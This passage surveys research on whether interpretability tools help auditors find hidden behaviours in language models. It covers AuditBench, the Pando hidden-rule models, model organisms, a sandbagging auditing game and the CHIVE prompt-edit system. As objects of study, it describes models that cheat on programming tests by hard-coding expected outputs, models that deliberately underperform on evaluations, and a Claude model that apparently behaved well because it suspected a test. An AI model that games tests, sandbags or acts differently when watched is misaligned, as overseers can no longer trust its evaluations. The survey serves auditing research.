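A white-box tool can also improve a lot with redesign. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the model answer more honestly, did more harm in AuditBench than any other tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a version with new contrasting examples and a different rule for applying the steering direction. With this version, the agent found the behaviour in about 83% to 91% of runs on document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Text completion with generated prompts did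 about as well. However, the experiment left out the conversation-trained models, on which nearly every tool had performed poorly.

### Why useful evidence didn't help the agent

Before the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool by itself. They either gave a language model the tool's output in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses, or had a judge decide whether the output was strong evidence of the behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests didn't improve the investigator agent, and the researchers give three reasons for this tool-to-agent gap.

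Agents often don't use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the reply with words that the model would probably have written anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. Petri, a program that holds test conversations with a model, supplied summaries of the 50 most suspicious conversations. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of their runs, they tested ideas from the summaries, such as the idea that the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering also distracted agents, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents then investigated those faults.

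The remaining reason is that evidence doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE tool returned a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is clearly relevant. But the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. A judge who already knows about the cheating would see the connection at once, and so will overrate such evidence.

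The SAE's best case was a model that criticises AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box baselines, prefilling and text completion with generated prompts. By the definition of uplift, the SAE passes easily if the baseline is chat, but its uplift over either black-box baseline is minus 7 runs out of 16.

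This case may also overstate how useful the SAE is. The researchers chose it as an illustration, and the model was one of 12 they had used to tune their tools, including the filter that selects which SAE features the agent sees. Six of those 12 were document-trained models with the milder training, the only type on which white-box tools as a group helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might have recognised the programming feature as a clue. But it might also get more out of plain chat, so the uplift from SAEs wouldn't necessarily grow.

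### Predicting decisions from a hidden rule

In the *Pando* experiments, the agent had much less opportunity to misuse a tool, because Zhong and colleagues gave it a fixed set of ten model decisions and did not let it choose the questions.

All 720 models are versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each receives ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and horsepower, and decides using a hidden rule, which is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might buy a car if it is red and has more than 200 horsepower. GPT-5.1 read the ten decisions and the tool's output and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 used to predict the model's decisions on 90 other inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

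| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

The column headings refer to how the team trained the models to explain themselves. When the explanations were absent or false, only gradients and relevance patching, two closely related methods, helped. Together they added about 3 to 5 points, while SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable gain. The gradient of a field measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if that part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this idea.

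Even the gradient methods have a strong competitor that doesn't use the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten decisions and takes a majority vote among them. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching, and 77.1% on models without explanations. The program has an unfair advantage because it was written with the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree. But its score means that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the information in the ten decisions, so a better reasoner might have gained some of those 3 to 5 points without a tool.

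Relevance patching's lead also shrank as the number of example decisions grew. With only three examples, it led by about 10 points on models with absent or false explanations. An auditor who can easily ask a model another 50 questions therefore has less need for its gradients.

The size of the benefit also depends on the score used. On models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4. Accuracy is harder to improve because a tool can show that horsepower matters without showing that the cut-off is 200, and the accuracy score requires both. An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses postcodes would care more about the F1 score.

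### What were the tools measuring?

Zhong and colleagues then examined why most of the tools failed. For 80 car-buying models, they turned each tool's output into an importance score for each of five fields. A useful score should be high when the model's rule uses the field and low when it doesn't. But a score could also depend on which field is being scored, or on that field's value. If a tool gave colour about 9 and fuel type about 3 in every model, the scores would look informative for any one model, but nobody could use them to work out its rule.

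To separate these influences, the team measured *R*², the share of the variation in scores that a set of factors accounts for. They started with the identity of the field, added its value, and finally added whether the field is in the rule. The last step gives:

$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2(\text{field, value, in rule}) - R^2(\text{field, value})$$

| Method | Share due to which field it is | Extra share due to being in the rule |
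|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | 0.555 |
| Gradients | 0.053 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.023 |
| SAE features, by strength | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variation in relevance patching's scores came from whether the rule used the field. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was. The researchers say the logit lens shows how the model represents the task, while gradients show how it makes the decision. The SAE features chosen by gradient reflected neither, and the researchers suggest that SAE features don't divide up the gradient well. The SAE scores predicted whether a field was in the rule no better than chance.

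This account fits the earlier steering results, in which many features responded to a concept in the text without affecting what the model wrote. For example, a feature for red cars can be accurately labelled and fire on every red car, whether or not colour affects the model's output.

The team also had a coding agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours looking for a better method. It tried 78 variants, including several based on SAE features, but improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points and found no new source of information inside the models.

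Zhong and colleagues argue that if tools fail in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed in real audits, which are harder. However, this assumes that the models trained for the experiment resemble real models in the ways that affect how well the tools work.

### Traces that training leaves behind

Model organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, which had taught them, for example, to believe false facts about baking or to give bad medical advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

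$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\right)$$

Here *h_j*(*x*) is the activation at token *j* of text *x*, and *N* is 10,000. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers steered it with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

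An investigator agent with this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, using at most five prompts per model. The best agent without it reached 39%, even with 50 prompts. This is a large improvement for a white-box method, but Minder and colleagues treat it mainly as a warning about the models. Every training example had the same theme, so a model could do better in training by always representing that theme, even in unrelated text.

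To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the part of the activations along this difference with the original model's values. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfit to the constant theme. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace.

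Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. When half the data was unrelated, no agent could reliably identify the subject any more. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the drop may have come from weakening the behaviour itself rather than making it harder to detect.

### The same quirk, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained three harmless quirks into two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they used up to seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often.

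The versions still differed greatly in how easily white-box tools could reveal the quirk, and the ranking of training methods changed from one quirk to another. Retraining with the examples in a different order made little difference, so luck in training doesn't explain the variation. But the submarine habit became harder to find when the team replaced rewritten real conversations with wholly invented ones.

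The most realistic method started from a partly trained model and added the quirk during a later stage of its original training, direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The team changed or added less than 2.5% of the pairs so that they favoured the quirk, then ran the stage as usual. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in only 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained models.

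The team got a similar effect more easily by training a clean model to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk. The average success rate on these imitators was 16.3%, although they showed the quirk about as often as the models they copied. This may be because the original models had also absorbed the odd style of their training examples. The imitators saw the quirk only in otherwise normal answers, so they may not have picked up that style.

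SAEs did poorly even on ordinary versions. On prompts unrelated to the quirk, the share of features with relevant labels exceeded the noise floor in only one of 12 models, and barely (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about military subjects, it exceeded the noise floor in all five submarine models. So the features were informative only to someone who already knew what subject to ask about. The SAE was small and the models had about a billion parameters, so a larger SAE or larger models might give better results.

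Mixing unrelated data into the training data didn't have the consistent effect that Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, the quirk became clearly harder to find in two, became clearly easier to find in two, and stayed about as hard to find in the other four. A developer therefore can't make a realistic test just by mixing in unrelated data.

### Does a damaged model make a fair test?

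Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended faults. The first KTO models in AuditBench often went on to write the user's reply after finishing their own. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the training data, where an error had replaced the chatbot's reply with a user's message in an average of 11.2% of examples. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments.

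Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that researchers should routinely check for such damage. They compared 80 of the *Pando* models with the original Gemma. On a standard conversation test, the models scored 85.7% as high as the original, and a judge could often tell that their reasoning was different. One model had shifted so far towards single-word answers that it gave no reasons when asked.

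Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained the 80 models with DPO, using the same hidden rules, and the models regained most of their general ability. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most, and changes in the quality scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Some of the logit lens's poor performance in *Pando* may therefore reflect damage to the models. Their paper doesn't report a similar link for SAEs, so it gives little reason to revise the SAE result.

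They found the same pattern in 19 of Szablewski's models. The closer a model's general knowledge was to the original's, the more clearly the logit lens revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). So a more realistic model isn't always harder to interpret, even though the most realistic training method in Szablewski's study usually made the other tools less successful.

They also built models with a more plausible fault, demographic bias in medical reasoning. One bias made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and another made it choose low doses for Asian patients. An investigator agent audited 163 of these models with chat alone or with one of three white-box tools: honesty steering, SAE features, or the Jacobian lens (a variant of the logit lens). A judge then rated the agent's description of the bias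 from 1 to 5.

All three tools helped with the racial bias. With the age bias, honesty steering lowered the rating by 0.21. The agent's performance without tools depended largely on whether the model mentioned the patient's race, age or sex in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79). If a model states the bias openly, reading its answers may be enough.

The link between retained ability and what the Jacobian lens revealed varied by bias. Among models with the racial bias, the lens revealed more in those with better medical knowledge, but among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation. These correlations cover only three biases, however many models the team trained, so they don't establish that damage causes the differences.

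The study suggests a simple repair. If *W*₀ stands for the original model's weights and *W*₁ for the weights after the bias training, the developer can use a mixture:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_1$$

At *q* = 1 the model keeps all of the training, and at *q* = 0 it is the original model. In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong as before at *q* = 0.8 and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Lower values of *q* restored more of the medical knowledge. Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in chat data, but Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against it because it changed how their models wrote out their reasoning. Their models' activations had already shown hardly any traces of the training.

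### When some of the models are innocent

In all these experiments, every model had a planted behaviour, so a tool's false alarms could waste the auditor's time but could never lead the auditor to flag a clean model. The UK AI Security Institute ran a stricter game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. The other three did not, but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, a second team had classified only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three clean models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

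The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew which models were underperforming. They found features related to programming errors and hedging in the two underperforming models. But on the same tests, the most active feature in ordinary Llama was labeled as refusing an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. The researchers remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. The most effective method in the game was training on one correct answer to a test, which doesn't involve interpreting activations. This was enough to restore an underperforming model's full ability on that test, though it sometimes improved the other models as well.

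## Do findings help when nobody knows what to look for?

SAE features can help people find unexpected patterns in large collections of text, sometimes better than methods without SAEs. But tools that read activations have not yet helped explain why models behave oddly in ordinary conversations. Both results bear on the claim that researchers had tested SAEs on the wrong tasks, which has been the main defence of SAEs since the negative results on classification and steering.

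### Acting on a concept or discovering one

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by distinguishing tasks that start with a concept from tasks that end with one. A shop that wants to detect refund requests starts with a concept, as does a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons. A shop that wants to know what its angriest emails have in common still has to find the concept. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs lost to baselines on tasks that start with a concept, but are especially good at finding unknown concepts.

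A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

The argument for using SAEs here is partly that training a probe or writing a prompt requires being able to name the concept first. An SAE instead provides a list of candidates that is long enough to cover many possibilities and short enough to search.

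Errors also matter less in discovery, because a bad suggestion only wastes the time spent checking it. Once a researcher has gotten a concept from a feature, they can have a language model mark which texts contain the concept instead of relying on the feature. The "living rooms" feature was a poor classifier because it didn't fire on French text, but it could still have prompted someone to check whether living rooms mattered.

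Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will care more about tasks with known concepts, and they don't rule out SAEs for those. Later results from AuditBench are a bigger problem for their argument. SAEs gave little benefit there, even though finding a model's hidden behaviour is a discovery task and the investigator agent didn't know what it was looking for.

### Finding out what makes people click

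One of the main successes Peng and colleagues cite is HypotheSAEs, a method they helped develop. The method, described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025), starts with texts that each have a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the whole text, and trains a small SAE on the embeddings. A regression with a penalty on its weights then picks a few features that predict the outcome, and GPT-4o describes what each feature responds to. Each description gives a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised get more clicks".

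The method chooses a feature because the feature predicts the outcome, but the researcher wants a description that predicts it. Movva and colleagues proved how much can be lost between the two:

$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\,\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\,\Pr[Z=0])}$$

*Z* is 1 if the feature fires on a text, and *Ẑ* is 1 if the text contains the concept in the description. Outcomes range from 0 to 1, and *S* is the difference in average outcome between texts with a value of 1 and texts with a value of 0. Precision is the share of texts with the concept that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept.

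Suppose a feature fires on 5% of a shop's emails. Of the customers who sent those emails, 60% later left, compared with 20% of the others, so *S*(*Z*) is 0.4. If the feature's description has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.85, δ is about 0.16, and the share who left must differ by at least 24 percentage points between customers whose emails fit the description and those whose emails don't. If precision falls to 0.6, δ rises to about 0.43, which is more than *S*(*Z*), so the formula no longer guarantees any difference.

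Accurate labels are therefore more clearly useful here than in steering, where label scores were only weakly related to results. Movva and colleagues also found in practice that descriptions predicted outcomes better when they matched their features more closely.

They compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups similar texts into topics, which a language model then labels. NLParam trains a small neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model describe its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples with their outcomes and asks for hypotheses directly. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses about headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, where the outcomes were clicks, star ratings and the speaker's party. GPT-4o-mini then marked which held-out texts fitted each hypothesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* gives the number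 that remained statistically significant when a regression included all 20 and corrected for multiple tests:

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the next best method had 24. It also added to the findings of an earlier study, which had used a language model to produce five hypotheses about the same headlines. Those five predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant.

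HypotheSAEs has a smaller lead in prediction. On headlines, its 20 hypotheses together had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for NLParam. On reviews, HypoGeniC explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than HypotheSAEs (78% against 76%), but HypoGeniC's most predictive hypotheses included "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. HypotheSAEs found that bad reviews mention food poisoning, aggressive staff and dishonest business practices, which a restaurant owner could act on.

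HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o for its descriptions. A current model that can read many more examples at once would be a harder baseline to beat. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of an SAE improving performance on a task people care about. But the hypotheses describe headlines and their readers, so their success doesn't show that SAE labels correctly describe how a language model works.

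### Spotting flaws in a dataset

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar use for SAEs in its experiment on harmful requests. An early version took its harmless examples from the Alpaca dataset and its harmful ones from HarmBench. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to represent question marks. The harmless set contained questions, but the harmful examples were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have learned to treat questions as safe.

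The team doubts that it would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, except by reading through the data. But the researchers who compared probes on 113 datasets found that an ordinary probe could expose a similar problem without an SAE. In one task, an SAE feature that fired mainly on punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it was also most active on punctuation, which would have led them to the same flaw in the dataset.

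Even a program that counted characters in the two sets would have found the question marks. The SAE is still convenient because its features often already have labels and can reveal separate cues, whereas a probe combines them into one score. The SAE also doesn't have to be trained on the model under study, since the flaw is in the data.

A probe needs two groups of texts to compare. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for odd patterns within a single collection. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features fired in each. For every pair of features, they then calculated how strongly the two go together:

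$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of texts in which feature *i* fires, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share in which features *i* and *j* both fire. If two features each fire in 10 of 1,000 texts, the score is 1 if they fire in the same 10 texts, about 0.33 if they share only one text, and 0 if they fire independently. Jiang and colleagues dropped pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because such pairs are unsurprising.

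Researchers tested this by adding texts with planted patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, to 990 ordinary texts. Some of the high-scoring pairs of SAE features matched the planted patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found the patterns only some of the time, and its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. There are almost 1.9 billion pairs of features, so an SAE is much better suited than a reader to checking them all. However, the researchers knew which pairs to look for. Someone who didn't would have to read through the results and decide which pairs meant anything.

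### How do two models differ?

A developer who releases a new version of a model wants to know how its behaviour has changed, including ways that nobody thought to test. Jiang and colleagues looked for such differences between models by comparing how often each SAE feature fired on their answers. They found, for example, that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities in a question about 20 percentage points more often than other frontier models. They reported that their method found bigger differences than two baselines that used only language models and cost two to eight times as much.

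*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with an improved baseline. In this baseline, a language model reads the two models' answers to each prompt and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables".

They also changed the scoring. Jiang and colleagues had measured how much more often a behaviour appeared in one model than in the other. Kempf and colleagues separated this into frequency, which is how often the hypothesis applies to a pair of answers, and accuracy, which is how often it then points to the right model:

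$$\text{difference} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right on them has a difference of 0.1. So does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, although it is almost no help in predicting any particular answer.

Each method proposed hypotheses based on 1,000 real prompts from users, and a judge model tested them on 500 others. Accuracy and frequency were similar for the two methods in all three experiments:

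- One version of Qwen 2.5 7B had learned to give risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice, but only the baseline noticed that its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original.
- One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Neither method found this, because the assumption never appeared openly in the model's answers.
- Both methods found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed an increase from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers.

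The descriptions differed more than the scores. The baseline found that the Gemini preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table. Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for details of wording and format, and language models for broader changes. Their main comparison doesn't measure cost, so the SAE method could still be worth using if it is cheaper.

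The scores cover only the differences a method proposed, so they don't show how many it missed. Kempf and colleagues think access to Gemma's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption about gender. But that model's behaviour was planted, unlike most behaviours that puzzle developers.

### Explaining odd behaviour with edited prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to find and explain behaviour that nobody planted. It works mainly on real conversations between users and chatbots, and has four steps:

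1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers 30 more times, and another language model applies the same yes-or-no question to every answer.
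4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations with high scores.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code that included a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma often worked through these steps correctly and then said the range was 2 to 9. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30.

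The agent then tried other edits:

| Version of the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, without the rest of the code | 93% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what they do | 73% |

The explanation was that names suggesting an upper and lower limit mislead Gemma, even though it can do the arithmetic. The surrounding code made little difference. With 30 answers per version, chance could explain the drop from 87% to 73% but not the drop to 3%.

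Such an investigation costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit, which anyone can check by running the edit again. They don't treat the written explanations as correct answers, since many probably miss something.

### Can the tools predict what an edit will do?

These experiments can be used to test interpretability tools. If a tool explains why Gemma gets the range wrong, its output should help someone predict that renaming the parameters will fix the mistake. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15, and left out results in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because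 each names a cause that the investigating agent had chosen to test.

A second agent, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It either had no tool or could make up to five calls to one of three. It could ask an activation oracle questions about part of the conversation, or choose up to 32 tokens per call and get natural language autoencoder descriptions or the most active SAE features with their labels. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

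| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning. Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's instructions and settings.

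The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The findings helped in some cases and hurt in others. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that adding "respond to user questions in natural language" to the prompt would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.25.

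In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues then searched the autoencoder's descriptions for explicit statements that the edited part of the prompt caused the behaviour. They found one for only 3 of the 479 true claims they examined, or 0.6%. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but didn't connect them.

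Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Used alone, they predicted which claims were true with an AUC of 0.60, but adding them to the predictions from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001. So the hints contained some information, but nearly all of it was already available from the conversation.

### Why might planted behaviours be easier?

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier audits to what the tools have to reveal. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that look out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active before the model replies but don't appear in the conversation. In the randomNum case, the cause is the combination of the names "max" and "min", which are both in the prompt. A tool that reports "max" and "min" is accurate but gives the predictor no new information.

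This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the task changed along with the models. The agent in this test already knows the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause, whereas an agent in an audit has to discover the behaviour. Running the same prediction test on models with planted behaviours would show how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

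The researchers also say that the link between cause and behaviour may not be visible in activations at all, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or circuits. Or activations may contain the link but current tools fail to describe it, in which case training the tools on this kind of data could help.

### Could someone have guessed the discoveries?

People who find these tools unreliable often still recommend them for generating hypotheses to check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this case for natural language autoencoders. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers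 left in the original language.

Karvonen and colleagues checked whether anyone needed the tool to think of this. They took four discoveries that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had made with the autoencoder and described each behaviour without its cause. They then asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three:

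| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | Training prompts translated, answers not | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | Had already worked out the answer itself | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Plans the rhyme before starting the line | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Keeps repeating a wrong answer | Had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10/10 | 10/10 |

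This weakens the case for the tool as a source of ideas. It weakens part of the defence of SAEs too, because Peng and colleagues also use the rhyming couplet as an example of discovering an unknown concept. If a language model can list the likely causes of a behaviour, the researcher mostly needs help deciding between them.

The check also has weaknesses. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so the details they chose may have hinted at them. Both models came out before the study of the autoencoder, but Anthropic researchers had already published the finding about rhymes in 2025, using the same couplet. Opus 4.5 may have read about it, which could be why it guessed planning first in 7 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.1 in only 2. The check also covered only four cases. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10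 to 100 attempts, but they haven't tested this more widely.

They also limit their conclusion to explaining a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It doesn't cover searching thousands of conversations for anything unusual, or working out what is odd about a model with a planted behaviour. It also doesn't apply to HypotheSAEs, because that method's hypotheses come from patterns across thousands of texts that no short description could capture.

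### What if nobody can run the edit?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to predict the result of an edit, because anyone who can send prompts to the model can make the edit and see what happens. They defend the prediction test as a stand-in for questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test but didn't say so. Developers already use interpretability tools on such questions without knowing how far to trust the answers. A tool that did well on questions with known answers would deserve more trust on these, and the researchers take the failure of these three tools as a bad sign for the harder cases.

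For the same reason, the predictors could read the model's activations but not change them. Steering the model or replacing some of its activations would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't cover methods that intervene inside a model, which many researchers use to test causal claims.

It is also unclear how much better a predictor could do, since some effects may be impossible to foresee. At least a small improvement is possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-397B on the results of other experiments run on that same model. It then beat Opus 4.8 by 0.033 in AUC on the full set of claims, including those with vague causes, without any interpretability tool.

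The most important restriction may be that CHIVE keeps only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can change. The cause of such a behaviour is visible to anyone who reads the conversation. The faulty translations that led to the Russian answers, however, were in the training data, so reading the conversation could not have revealed them. A tool that reads activations has more to offer in cases like that, but this test leaves them out.

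## What does the test prove, and should every finding have to pass it?

Passing a downstream-task test shows that a finding helped with one task, which is some evidence that the finding is true but doesn't prove it. Failing is usually weaker evidence that the finding is false, because a true finding can fail for many reasons. Most researchers who favour these tests don't think every finding should have to pass one, and they disagree about how much untested work to accept.

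### Can a false finding pass?

An intervention can work even if its description is wrong. One of the features that CRISP suppressed to remove hazardous biology knowledge had a label about flowers. A harder case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more when Anthropic subtracted directions related to being tested. This suggests that the model had behaved well because it suspected a test, but Google DeepMind points out that the directions might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting them caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but the task score would be the same either way.

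A label can also help an auditor just by suggesting a good question. In AuditBench, feature labels about AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy, which exposed one model's tendency to criticise AI regulation. A note reading "ask about AI policy" might have helped as much, whether or not the labels were accurate.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain the gap between useful and true with a scheme called Pearl's causal ladder. It has three levels, and evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. They use refusal as their example:

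| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict whether the model refuses? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The model computes refusal here |
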